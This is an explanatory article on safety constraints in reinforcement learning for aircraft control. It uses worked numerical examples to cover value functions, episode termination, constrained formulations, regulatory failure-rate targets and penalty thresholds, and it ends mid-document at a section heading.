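# Safety constraints in reinforcement learning for flight control and other safety-critical control, and how value functions reflect violations

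## Control by reinforcement learning and what a value function measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. It receives a numerical score after each step and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total. Engineers use it to train controllers, including controllers for aircraft. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) lists flight control, collision avoidance, air traffic flow, maintenance scheduling and airline seat pricing among its uses. A bad decision in flight control can destroy the aircraft, so whatever else the controller achieves, it has to keep within limits called safety constraints, such as staying below the angle at which the wing stalls or keeping clear of other traffic.

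The learning algorithm works only with scores, so whether the finished controller respects a limit depends on how the limit affects the score. That effect also appears in the value function, which measures the score still to come.

### An aircraft as a decision problem

At each time step, the controller reads the state, a list of quantities describing the aircraft at that moment, and picks an action. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (2026), the task is to bring a simulated F-18 fighter out of a flat spin, and the state includes airspeed, angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), sideslip, bank angle and the rates of rotation about three axes. Actions are usually commands to the throttle and control surfaces. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld,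 Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a neural network that sets the throttle and all the control surfaces on a small drone 50 times a second.

The policy is the rule the controller uses to choose an action in each state. It may specify one action per state or assign probabilities to several. If the state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future, the problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward for each step, and a discount factor. Control engineers call the aircraft the plant, and they usually minimise costs instead of maximising rewards.

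The designer specifies the task through the reward. For a path-following controller, *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up nine tracking terms, each of which shrinks exponentially as its error grows, and subtracts penalties for abrupt control movements and for pushing the actuators close to their limits. Because the reward is a single sum, good tracking can offset these penalties.

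### Return, value and the critic

The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards weighted less. If γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, then

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away carries a weight of 0.37. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes discounting by γ as equivalent to assuming a 1 − γ chance that the run ends at the next step. A controller with γ = 0.99 therefore plans as if it had about 100 steps left. At 50 steps a second, that is two seconds of flight, which is short for an aeroplane. Van Hamersveld and colleagues raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to encourage longer planning, which extends the horizon to about 20 seconds at the same rate.

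The value function V(s) is the expected return when the aircraft starts in state s and follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return when it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Comparing Q across actions shows which departures from the policy would increase the expected return.

Since the return from now equals the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step, the values of neighbouring states have to agree with one another. This is the Bellman equation:

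V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state and E takes the average over whatever chance enters the step. For the best possible policy, the equation has a maximum over actions in front of the average.

Early methods kept a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. These tables become too large for aircraft because eight state variables, each divided into 20 bands, give 25.6 billion states. Current methods use a critic, which is a learned approximation of a value function and normally a neural network. After each step, the algorithm compares the critic's estimate for the old state, V(s), with r + γV(s′), which uses slightly more information because it includes one real reward. The algorithm uses the difference, called the temporal-difference error, to correct the critic. It also uses the error to improve the actor, the part of the program that holds the policy, as the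 review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes.

Nothing in these definitions mentions safety. A stall changes V only through the rewards that it adds or takes away.

### How an episode ends

Training proceeds in episodes, each a single run from a starting state until an end condition is met. In the interceptor simulation of van Hamersveld and colleagues, an episode ends when the drone reaches its target, passes it, or goes four seconds without detecting it. It also ends if the drone stalls, descends below 10 metres, climbs above 1,000 metres, goes out of bounds, or reaches the time limit.

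The value function must treat these endings in two different ways. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used software interface for such simulations, separates termination from truncation. Termination depends on the state, such as when the aircraft has crashed or finished its task. No reward can follow, so the value after that point is zero. Truncation occurs when a time limit ends a flight that could have continued, so the algorithm still adds the critic's estimate for the last state.

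Attitude control, which means holding a commanded orientation, has no natural end, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) stops its training episodes after 2,000 steps of 0.01 seconds. An algorithm that recorded these cutoffs as terminations would assign the same future value, zero, to an aircraft flying well as to one that had crashed. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls this a common mistake and gives the correct learning target as the reward r alone when the task truly ends and r + γV(s′) at every other step, including timeouts.

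The rule for ending episodes can change a policy by itself. In *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the first trained models could not restore the flight path without also rolling the wings level. The designers then ended any episode in which the load on the aircraft fell below −2 g. The new policy kept the aircraft rolled past the vertical while it restored the flight path, then levelled the wings, presumably because pushing the nose down from upright produces strong negative loads.

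### Two ways to climb

In an invented example, an aircraft can climb under either of two policies. The cautious policy earns a reward of 1.0 per step and never stalls. The aggressive policy climbs more steeply and earns 1.2 per step, but it stalls with probability 0.001 on each step, and a stall ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99. For simplicity, every moment of the climb counts as the same state, so each policy has a single value.

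For the cautious policy, the Bellman equation reads V = 1.0 + 0.99V, which gives

V = 1.0 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.0 / 0.01 = 100.

The aggressive policy collects 1.2 and then continues with probability 0.999. With probability 0.001 it stalls, and the value after a stall is zero. So V = 1.2 + 0.99 × (0.999V + 0.001 × 0), and

V = 1.2 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) = 1.2 / 0.01099 = 109.2.

The policy that stalls has the higher return, so an algorithm that maximises return will select it, even though it stalls on average once in about 17 minutes of climbing if each step lasts one second.

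Q shows how training would reach the aggressive policy. Suppose the current policy is cautious, and the algorithm considers taking one aggressive step and then returning to caution. That step is worth 1.2 + 0.99 × 0.999 × 100 = 100.1, compared with 100 for staying cautious. The gain is small, but it moves training towards the aggressive policy at every step of the climb.

The stall does leave a mark on the value. Without any stalls the aggressive policy would be worth 1.2/0.01 = 120, so the risk takes 10.8 off. The whole of that amount is lost future reward, since the example subtracts nothing for the stall itself. Raise the stall probability to 0.01 and the loss becomes much larger:

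V = 1.2 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 1.2 / 0.0199 = 60.3.

The cautious policy now has a much higher expected return. The two policies have equal expected returns at a stall probability of about 0.002, or one stall in 495 steps. An algorithm with these rewards takes the risk only below that rate.

The formula also shows that a chance of ending the episode has the same effect as a lower discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 0.999 chance of continuing at each step, the effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.98901. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this effect by lowering the discount factor at each violation while the simulated run continues.

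The ranking depends on the designer's discount factor as much as on the aircraft. Van Hamersveld and colleagues raised γ to 0.999 for their drone. With that γ and the original stall probability of 0.001, the cautious policy is worth 1,000 and the aggressive one 600. The order has reversed although the aircraft, the rewards and the danger are the same as before, so a high value is poor evidence that a policy is safe.

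The critic must also learn this average from errors of very different sizes. Suppose that it already estimates the aggressive policy's value correctly, at 109.2. On 999 steps out of 1,000 the aircraft survives, and the temporal-difference error is +0.108. On the remaining step it stalls, and the error is −108. These errors cancel on average, but a batch of training data without a stall pushes the estimate up towards 120.

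### Constraints and objectives

When a designer adds several objectives into one reward, a gain in one can offset a loss in another. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of drones that serve as flying radio stations. Their reward is service quality minus weighted penalties for energy use, collisions, and other violations. If the weights on the safety terms are too small, the learned policy may break the safety rules and still earn a higher total reward.

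A constraint is a requirement that the policy must meet however much reward it gives up by doing so. Policies that violate it are excluded before returns are compared. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) formulate the problem as finding the highest expected return among only those controllers that avoid failure from every state where avoiding it is possible. Under the constraint "never stall", the aggressive climb is excluded and the cautious climb is chosen, with a return of 100. Even a reward of 12 per step, or 1,200 in total, would not make the aggressive policy admissible.

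Many real requirements permit a small amount of violation, because no aircraft flies with zero risk. A policy breaks such a constraint only when it exceeds the permitted amount, and earning more reward still does not raise that amount. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no built-in way to express such a limit, so designers must add one, for instance by subtracting a penalty for each violation or by tracking violations in a separate cost value function.

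### Failure sets and viability kernels

A safety constraint requires a defined failure set, which is the set of states that the aircraft must never enter, such as a stall or contact with the ground. The designer chooses where the boundary of this set lies. For example, van Hamersveld and colleagues end an episode for stalling only when the angle of attack passes 60 degrees, although an ordinary wing stalls at about 15 degrees. A count of terminated episodes in that simulator would miss many stalls that a pilot would recognise.

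A system can be outside the failure set and still be unable to avoid entering it, so avoiding the set one step at a time is not enough. For example, suppose an aircraft is diving at 45 degrees and a constant 100 metres per second, and can curve its path upwards with an acceleration of at most 2 g. Its tightest arc has a radius of 510 metres, so it loses about 149 metres of height before it flies level. At 100 metres above the ground, it can no longer avoid a crash, even though it is intact and its controls work.

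The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can avoid the failure set forever. Massiani and colleagues point out that an aircraft that leaves the kernel fails within a finite time, so the kernel is the largest set of states that can be called safe. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) illustrates this with a toy spaceship that has five states. State 5 is the crash, and in state 4 the ship has not yet crashed but cannot avoid crashing. States 1, 2 and 3 form the kernel. State 3 belongs to it even though the ship cannot return from there to states 1 or 2, because the ship can still avoid crashing indefinitely.

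*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes how a computer can find the kernel by trimming when the states and actions are few enough to list. The computer starts with every state-action pair that does not fail immediately. It deletes the pairs that lead to a state with no remaining actions, then removes any state that has lost its last action, and repeats until nothing changes. For the diving aircraft, the early rounds would remove states just above the ground, and later rounds would remove higher ones, up to the height at which a pull-out still succeeds.

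*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) requires that a policy avoid failure with probability one. If every policy carries some risk from gusts, however small, no state meets that definition. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only that some policy stay out of the failure set with probability at least 1 − δ over a fixed number of steps. The same behaviour can therefore be acceptable over a short horizon but not over a long one. For example, the aggressive climb avoids failure with probability 0.95 over 50 steps, but only 0.37 over 1,000 steps.

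The kernel depends on the aircraft and its surroundings, not on the policy, so a policy can start inside it and still fail. The cautious policy stays safe, so a safe course exists and both climbs begin inside the kernel. The aggressive policy gradually loses that safety.

Aeronautical engineers draw a similar distinction between two kinds of flight envelope. Loss of control in flight is the most common primary cause of fatal accidents, according to *Probabilistic Flight Envelope Estimation with Application to Unstable Overactuated Aircraft* (2020), and it occurs when an aircraft leaves its safe flight envelope. Conventional envelopes bound slow quantities such as altitude and airspeed in steady flight, so they leave out the dynamics that determine whether the aircraft can recover. *Loss of Control Prevention of an Agile Aircraft* (2024) contrasts them with a dynamic envelope, which is similar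 to the viability kernel and contains the states in which safe control is assured.

An ordinary value function does not mark the edge of the kernel. Suppose that an aircraft has 50 steps left before an unavoidable crash and collects a reward of 1.2 on each of them. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value is 1.2 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/0.01 = 47.4, which is well above zero even though the crash is certain. Safety value functions instead record the smallest safety margin along the future path, which shows whether the aircraft will violate a safety constraint.

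### Violations in training and in service

A controller can break its constraints while it is learning or after it has entered service, and satisfying them at one stage does not guarantee satisfying them at the other. Learning requires trying actions with unknown results, and some of those actions fail. A million training steps under the aggressive climb would produce about a thousand stalls. In a simulator, those stalls only use computing time, but Bista notes that a real drone cannot crash thousands of times to learn. This is a main reason for training in simulation, learning from recorded data, or putting a safety filter between the policy and the controls.

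*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* aims to minimise failures during learning itself. This is harder than making only the final policy safe, because protection has to work from the first flights, when the critic's estimates are least accurate. Massiani and colleagues instead study whether the best policy is safe once learning has finished. Their approach suits a controller that trains in simulation, where stalls do no harm as long as the final policy avoids them. But the simulator may leave out conditions found in real flight. The 2019 attitude controller trained without wind or turbulence, so a lack of failures in training could not show how the policy would behave in gusts.

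## Writing a safety requirement as a cost and a limit

A designer must express a requirement such as "never stall" in numbers before a learning algorithm can use it. Designers usually attach a cost to each step, separate from the reward, and set a limit on that cost. The problem of maximising expected return while keeping expected cost below a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The designer has to decide what counts as a violation, over what period violations add up, and how much violation is acceptable.

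### What to count, and over what period

Suppose the designer limits the angle of attack to 12 degrees on a wing that stalls at about 15. One flight exceeds the limit by 1 degree for 10 seconds, and another exceeds it by 8 degrees for 2 seconds, which is well into a stall. An event count gives both flights a score of 1. Time outside the limit is 10 seconds for the first flight and 2 for the second, so the flight that never stalled looks five times worse. Multiplying the size of the exceedance by its duration gives 10 and 16 degree-seconds, and only this measure ranks the stalled flight as worse. An event count is the natural choice for mid-air collisions, because every collision is severe.

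Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, measure violation by size. If c is the cost of a state and τ is the highest safe cost, the violation is c − τ when c is above τ, and zero otherwise. They object to the more common method of limiting the expected total cost of an episode, because many low-cost steps can offset one dangerous step. For example, in an episode of 100 steps with τ = 0.2, a corresponding limit on the total would be 20. If 99 steps cost 0.1 each and one costs 1.0, the total is 10.9, which is within the limit even though one step reached five times the highest safe cost. Under the step-wise measure, that step has a violation of 0.8.

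The period can be a single step, a flight, a flight hour or the whole of training. Xiong and colleagues add up violations over the whole of training and prove that, in the worst case, the total grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps. An algorithm that does not know in advance which states are unsafe has to discover some of them by entering them. A designer who wants no violations during training therefore has to supply some knowledge beforehand, such as a region known to be safe.

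### Seven forms of limit

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven common ways to state the limit. In the table, cₜ is the cost at step t, between 0 and 1; γ is the discount factor for costs; F is the set of unsafe states; and d is the limit. Sums are over all steps of an episode. E is an average over runs, and P is a probability.

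| Form | Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | E[ Σ γᵗcₜ ] ≤ d | The discounted total, averaged over runs, stays within d |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | The same, with cₜ = 1 inside F and 0 outside | The average discounted number of steps in F stays within d |
| Joint chance constraint | P( sₜ is in F for some t ) ≤ d | At most a fraction d of runs ever enter F |
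| Expected cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t | The average cost at each step stays within that step's limit |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | P( Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ d ) = 1 | Every run's total stays within d, apart from runs of probability zero |
| Almost-sure limit at each step, fixed | P( cₜ ≤ d ) = 1 for every t | No step ever costs more than d |
| Almost-sure limit at each step, varying | P( cₜ ≤ dₜ ) = 1 for every t | No step ever costs more than that step's limit |

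Expected cumulative cost is among the most popular forms of safety constraint. It has the same structure as the return, so an algorithm that learns a value function can learn a cost value function in the same way. The survey lists more than twenty algorithms for this form and only four for joint chance constraints, which are hard to solve directly.

An expected cost has the drawback of averaging over starting states as well as over chance. Suppose a policy is safe from 99 out of 100 starting conditions but always stalls from the last one, such as heavy icing on the wing. Without discounting, its expected cost is 0.01, the same as that of a policy with a 1% risk from every starting condition.

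Almost-sure limits rule out the icing case because they apply to every run. Wachi and colleagues note that these stricter limits usually lower the reward. In gusty air, there may be no policy that satisfies them. Algorithms for cumulative limits typically aim to satisfy them after training, while algorithms for almost-sure limits at each step typically try to guarantee safety during training as well.

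### Which limits imply which

An almost-sure limit on cost implies the same limit on the average, because if no run's cost exceeds d, the average cannot exceed d. The converse is false, because the average can stay within d even when a few runs greatly exceed it.

A limit on the expected number of violations also gives a limit on the chance of any violation. Let N be the number of steps that a run spends in the failure set. If the run never enters the set, N is 0. If it does enter, N is at least 1. So a variable that equals 1 when any violation occurs, and 0 otherwise, can never be larger than N. Taking the average of both gives

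P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

If the average number of violating steps per flight is at most 0.01, then at most 1% of flights contain a violation. Wachi and colleagues prove the same bound by adding the chances of being in the failure set at each step, since the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances.

The bound can be very conservative. If a policy stalls on one flight in 1,000 and then stays stalled for 100 steps, its chance of stalling is 0.001, but its expected number of stalled steps is 0.1. A limit of 0.01 on E[N] would reject this policy, even though its chance of stalling is a tenth of the 1% the designer meant to allow.

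The designer can remove the discrepancy by applying the cost only the first time the system enters the failure set. N is then either 0 or 1, so its average equals the probability of a violation. The designer can do this by ending the episode at the first violation or, if the flight has to continue, by adding a flag to the state that records whether a violation has already happened.

A small limit on the risk at each step can still allow a large total risk. The aggressive climb from the earlier example keeps the chance of a stall to at most 0.001 at every step, yet it has a 63% chance of stalling within 1,000 steps. To guarantee a total risk of at most 1% over 1,000 steps, the designer would have to divide that 1% among the steps, allowing each a risk of only 0.00001.

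Cumulative limits and limits at each step are also related through a running budget. The budget b starts at d, and after each step the controller updates it:

bₜ₊₁ = (bₜ − cₜ)/γ

The discounted total stays within d exactly when no step's cost exceeds the remaining budget, because costs are never negative and an overspent budget cannot recover. Wachi and colleagues use the budget to turn an almost-sure cumulative limit into a varying limit at each step. This limit depends on what has happened so far in the run, so the policy needs the remaining budget as part of its state. For a limit on expected cumulative cost, they use the expected remaining budget as the limit at each step. The expected remaining budget depends on the policy, so a designer cannot write down the step limits before training.

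### Why a discounted limit is not a probability limit

The bound P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] holds because each violation adds 1 to N. In a discounted sum, a violation at step t adds only γᵗ, so the expected sum can be less than the probability of a violation.

For the aggressive climb, let D be the discounted failure value: the expected discounted cost when a stall costs 1 and everything else costs nothing. On the next step the aircraft either stalls, with probability 0.001, or continues with the same prospects as before. So

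D = 0.99 × (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × D), and D = 0.00099 / 0.01099 = 0.090.

A designer who sets a limit of 0.1 and reads it as "at most a 10% chance of stalling" will accept this policy even though it stalls in 63% of 1,000-step climbs. If the climb went on indefinitely, a stall would be certain, but D would still be 0.090.

D is the probability of stalling over a horizon of about 100 steps, which is the horizon that a discount factor of 0.99 implies. The chance of stalling within exactly 100 steps is 9.5%, which is close to D.

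Discounting gives late failures very little weight in the total. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to stall at step 460 has a discounted failure value of less than 0.01. The same problem affects a limit on the discounted cost that must hold almost surely. If the budget is 0.5, a stall with a cost of 1 breaks the limit on the first step but stays within it from step 69 onwards, because 0.99⁶⁹ is just under 0.5.

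A discounted limit can still guarantee a low probability of stalling if it is tight enough. Any stall within the first H steps contributes at least γᴴ to D, so the chance of such a stall is at most D/γᴴ. For 1,000 steps, γᴴ is 0.000043, and guaranteeing a chance of at most 1% requires D to be below 4.3 × 10⁻⁷. If the designer knew the risk was the same on every step, a limit of about 0.001 would be enough. The guaranteed limit is over 2,000 times stricter because it has to cover policies whose stalls all come late.

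Changing the discounting is usually better. In the survey's definitions, the cost has its own discount factor, so the designer can keep 0.99 for rewards and use 0.9999 for costs. D for the aggressive climb then rises from 0.09 to 0.91, making the danger clear. If episodes have a fixed length, the designer can leave costs undiscounted and get a true bound on the probability.

### Targets for transport aircraft

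Aviation regulators already publish limits on how often equipment may endanger a large passenger aircraft. In the United States, the binding text is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness rules, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). It sorts failure conditions by severity and sets the permitted frequency in words. For example, a catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to occur in the total operational life of all aeroplanes of the type. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a separate guidance document, gives the corresponding figures.

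| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort to passengers, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
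| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

Because the wording is "on the order of", the FAA may accept a result up to three times the figure for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets the same thresholds for major, hazardous and catastrophic conditions in *CS-25 Amendment 24* (January 2020). Both agencies have since proposed changes to their rules for large aeroplanes. The topics of EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2026) include safety assessment standards and the older term "improbable failure condition". In June 2026 the FAA proposed a broader modernisation of its certification standards.

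Regulators derived the figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour by a rough division. Serious accidents used to occur about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, so regulators wanted new designs to have at most one such accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. They then assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's description, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share. The FAA traces this reasoning to the British certification of Concorde. The limit of 10⁻⁹ applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. In exceptional cases where a designer cannot practicably meet it, EASA can accept a total on the order of 10⁻⁷ for all catastrophic system failures, if the design uses well-proven methods and the designer analyses each condition in a structured way.

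A design can meet the 10⁻⁹ probability figure and still not comply, because the binding rule also forbids any catastrophic condition that results from a single failure, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA adds that a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not show compliance if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

The rule also covers equipment, such as a stall warning system, but not flying qualities, such as how the aircraft stalls. A learned controller would count as equipment, but a policy that picks a bad action in some state is arguably closer to a design error than to a random breakdown. For complex systems, EASA's guidance deals with design errors mainly through development assurance, a process of specification and checking that becomes stricter as the possible consequences get worse. The probability target alone therefore does not determine whether a regulator would approve a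 learned policy.

### From flight hours to control steps

A controller that makes 50 decisions a second makes 180,000 in an hour. Dividing an hourly limit of 10⁻⁹ by 180,000 gives a permitted probability of about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ per decision, or one catastrophic outcome in 180 trillion decisions.

An algorithm that estimates average cost from simulated flights cannot work with a limit this small. A billion training steps amount to about 5,600 hours of flight. A policy that exactly meets the limit would average 0.0000056 catastrophes in that time. A policy 1,000 times worse would average 0.0056, so more than 99% of its training runs would contain none. Both policies would then have an estimated cost of zero, and the algorithm could not identify the safer one. Raising the cost of a catastrophe from 1 to a billion would not help, because the data would still contain no catastrophes.

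The critic has a similar problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant risk of 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ per step gives a discounted failure value of about 5.5 × 10⁻¹³. The critic could distinguish a policy at the target from one that fails twice as often only if its error were smaller than that.

Limits on average cost are therefore more useful for events that appear often in training. A warning boundary crossed once in 10,000 steps would be crossed 100,000 times in a billion steps, which is enough to learn from. The designer can limit these crossings during training and support the target for catastrophic events through other means, such as independent protection systems, mathematical analysis and statistical testing.

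If a failure is dangerous only in one phase of flight, the FAA applies the target per flight and does not let the designer average the risk over the whole flight's hours. An automatic landing controller that is active for one minute makes 3,000 decisions, and their combined risk must stay within 10⁻⁹. Averaging over a five-hour flight would permit five times as much risk in each landing.

### Choosing a form for each requirement

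An almost-sure limit at each step suits actuator constraints. The designer knows exactly how far and how fast a rudder can move, and the cost depends mainly on the command. The controller can clip any excessive command to the limit, so the constraint holds in every state from the first training flight.

Envelope limits usually need two constraints. The first is a joint chance constraint, which keeps the probability of ever crossing the outer boundary during the flight small. Beyond this boundary, the aircraft stalls or breaks up. In training, the designer can replace this constraint with an undiscounted cost applied on first entry. The designer also has to exclude states from which no action can rule out crossing the boundary later. Xiong and colleagues find these states by working backwards from the unsafe ones, much as the trimming procedure finds a viability kernel. For the second constraint,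 the designer can set a warning margin inside the outer boundary, such as the 12-degree limit above, and limit the expected value of the size of an exceedance multiplied by its duration.

A violation of separation from other aircraft is best treated as a single event. In a near mid-air collision (NMAC), two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If they stay that close for two seconds, a controller running at 50 steps a second records 100 violating steps but only one NMAC has occurred. Assigning a cost of 1 once per encounter, if an NMAC occurs, makes the expected cost equal to the probability of an NMAC in that encounter. The designer can then multiply by the number of encounters per flight hour to get the NMAC rate per flight hour.

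Some requirements, such as lowering the landing gear before descending below a certain height, concern the order of events rather than an amount. Wachi and colleagues note that researchers have written safety constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen before, after or until something else.

An expected cumulative cost, such as the average excess acceleration over a flight, works well for passenger comfort. A smooth cruise can reasonably make up for a bumpy minute, and discounting does little harm because no single bump matters much. The FAA classes some physical discomfort as a minor condition and does not require a numerical analysis of it. Acceleration strong enough to injure passengers is at least a major condition, with a target probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, so it needs a separate limit that a smooth cruise cannot offset.

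## Putting the violation into the reward with penalties and early termination

The simplest way to keep a controller within a limit is to change the reward and leave the learning algorithm alone. The designer can subtract a penalty when a violation occurs, or end the episode there so that the aircraft receives no further reward. Designers also penalize other events, such as a correction by a safety filter or an alert from the ACAS X collision avoidance logic. Each penalty or termination lowers the value of the states that lead to it, and the policy changes only if the reduction is large enough.

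### The break-even penalty

Suppose the designer of the climbing aircraft subtracts a penalty P whenever it stalls. The cautious climb never stalls, so its value stays at 100. The aggressive climb earns 1.2 per step and stalls with probability 0.001, and its Bellman equation becomes

V = 1.2 + 0.99 × (0.999V − 0.001P), so V = (1.2 − 0.00099P) / 0.01099.

Setting this equal to 100 gives a break-even penalty of about 102. With a penalty of 50, the aggressive climb is worth 104.7, so the algorithm still selects it. With a penalty of 200, it is worth 91.2, so the algorithm selects the cautious climb.

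We can also write this value as V = 109.2 − 0.090P, where 109.2 is the return without a penalty and 0.090 is the discounted failure value D of the aggressive climb. The penalty P is therefore the amount by which the value falls per unit of discounted failure.

The break-even penalty rises as stalls become rarer. For a stall probability of p per step, it is 0.202/p − 100, or 1,920 when p is one in 10,000 and about 202,000 when p is one in a million. A penalty of 200 may stop the stalls early in training but fail later if the algorithm learns an equally steep climb that stalls a tenth as often.

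### A finite penalty that guarantees safety

Massiani and colleagues prove that some finite penalty is always large enough, assuming that the dynamics are deterministic (the same action in the same state always has the same result), that rewards are bounded, and that an aircraft outside the viability kernel fails within a known number of steps, T, whatever it does. The penalised value of a state is the highest achievable value of the return minus γᵗP, where t is the step at which failure occurs. If failure never occurs, nothing is subtracted.

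Their condition for safety compares the best way of being outside the kernel with the worst way of staying inside it:

r_leave + γV_out < r_stay + γV_in

On the left, r_leave is the largest reward for any action that does not lead into the kernel, and V_out is the highest penalised value of any state outside the kernel. On the right, r_stay is the smallest reward for an action that leads into the kernel, and V_in is the lowest value of any state inside it under the best safe policy. If the inequality holds, the aircraft never leaves the kernel under any optimal policy.

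A penalty can always make the inequality hold, because every state outside the kernel leads to failure within T steps, so raising P lowers V_out as far as necessary. Any penalty above the following threshold is enough:

P* = [ r_out(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_leave − r_stay)/γ − V_in ] / γᵀ

where r_out is the largest reward available outside the kernel. The first term in the bracket is the most that the aircraft could collect on its way to failure. The second is the immediate gain from leaving, and the third is the value it gives up. The division by γᵀ is there because a penalty T steps away counts for only γᵀ of its size.

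Dividing by γᵀ can affect the threshold more than anything else does. For T = 100 steps, 1/γᵀ is 2.7 when γ is 0.99 and about 37,600 when γ is 0.9. Suppose a badly designed reward gives 3 per step in a steep dive and 1 per step in level flight, and an aircraft too low to pull out takes up to 100 steps to hit the ground. The threshold is then about 255 with γ = 0.99 and about 837,000 with γ = 0.9. At 50 decisions a second, 100 steps last only two seconds. A ten-second dive takes 500 steps, so 1/γᵀ is 152 at γ = 0.99, but only 1.6 at the 0.999 that van Hamersveld and colleagues chose for their drone.

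*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) reaches a similar result with a different penalty, in which the unsafe state lasts forever and carries a penalty of C on every step. The same comparison between the best unsafe course and the worst safe one gives a threshold for C of (r_max − r_min)/γᵀ − r_max, where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards. For the dive with γ = 0.99, the threshold is 2.5 per step, or a discounted total of 246 from the moment of impact, close to the 255 above.

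### Why a larger penalty leaves safe values alone

Once P exceeds the threshold, every optimal policy that starts inside the kernel stays there. Such a policy never fails, so it never incurs the penalty, and raising P further, say from 1,000 to a million, changes no value inside the kernel. These values equal those of the original problem with the constraint imposed directly. Massiani and colleagues call a penalised value function a "safe value function" if all of its optimal policies avoid failure and earn the highest return that any safe policy can.

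Values outside the kernel keep falling as the penalty P grows. Without a penalty, an aircraft 50 steps from an unavoidable crash had a value of 47.4, which did not reflect the danger. A penalty of 1,000 for the crash lowers that value by 0.99⁵⁰ × 1,000 = 605, to −558. If the penalty is large enough, every state outside the kernel has a lower value than every state inside it, so a single cut-off value separates the two.

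Massiani and colleagues also show that the penalty needed depends on the task reward. They simulate a satellite that fails if it comes too low or drifts out of radio range, with γ = 0.6 and a target height of 10. If the reward is 1 at rest at the target and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty gives a safe value function. If the reward is instead 1 whenever the height is within 1 unit of the target, whatever the speed, the satellite can collect reward while already bound to fail, and the penalty has to reach 111. A third reward, which is reduced for high speed and for thrust, gives some safe states lower values than unsafe ones, and the penalty has to reach 136. Adding seemingly harmless guidance to the reward can therefore make a previously adequate penalty too small.

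In another of their examples, a robot driving on a shelf earns −1 per second until it reaches the far end. If it goes over the edge, it earns +1 per second while it falls. With a horizon of one second, the necessary penalty is 4.4 for a one-second fall and 295 for a five-second fall. They conclude that when one unrecoverable state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. For an aircraft, that favours penalising entry into an unrecoverable spin over penalising impact with the ground.

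Two of the assumptions are hard to meet in flight. Smooth equations of motion can allow an aircraft just outside the kernel to take arbitrarily long to fail, in which case no bound T exists. The theorem also concerns exact value functions. In a neural network, updating one state's value changes the values of nearby states, so a heavy penalty just outside the kernel can lower values just inside it. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for a learned critic.

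A very large penalty also makes it harder for the critic to learn from rare stalls. The aggressive climb has a 1-in-1,000 chance of stalling at each step. With P = 10,000, the temporal-difference error on a stall changes from −108 to about −9,100, and a batch of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing no stalls.

### When no policy is free of risk

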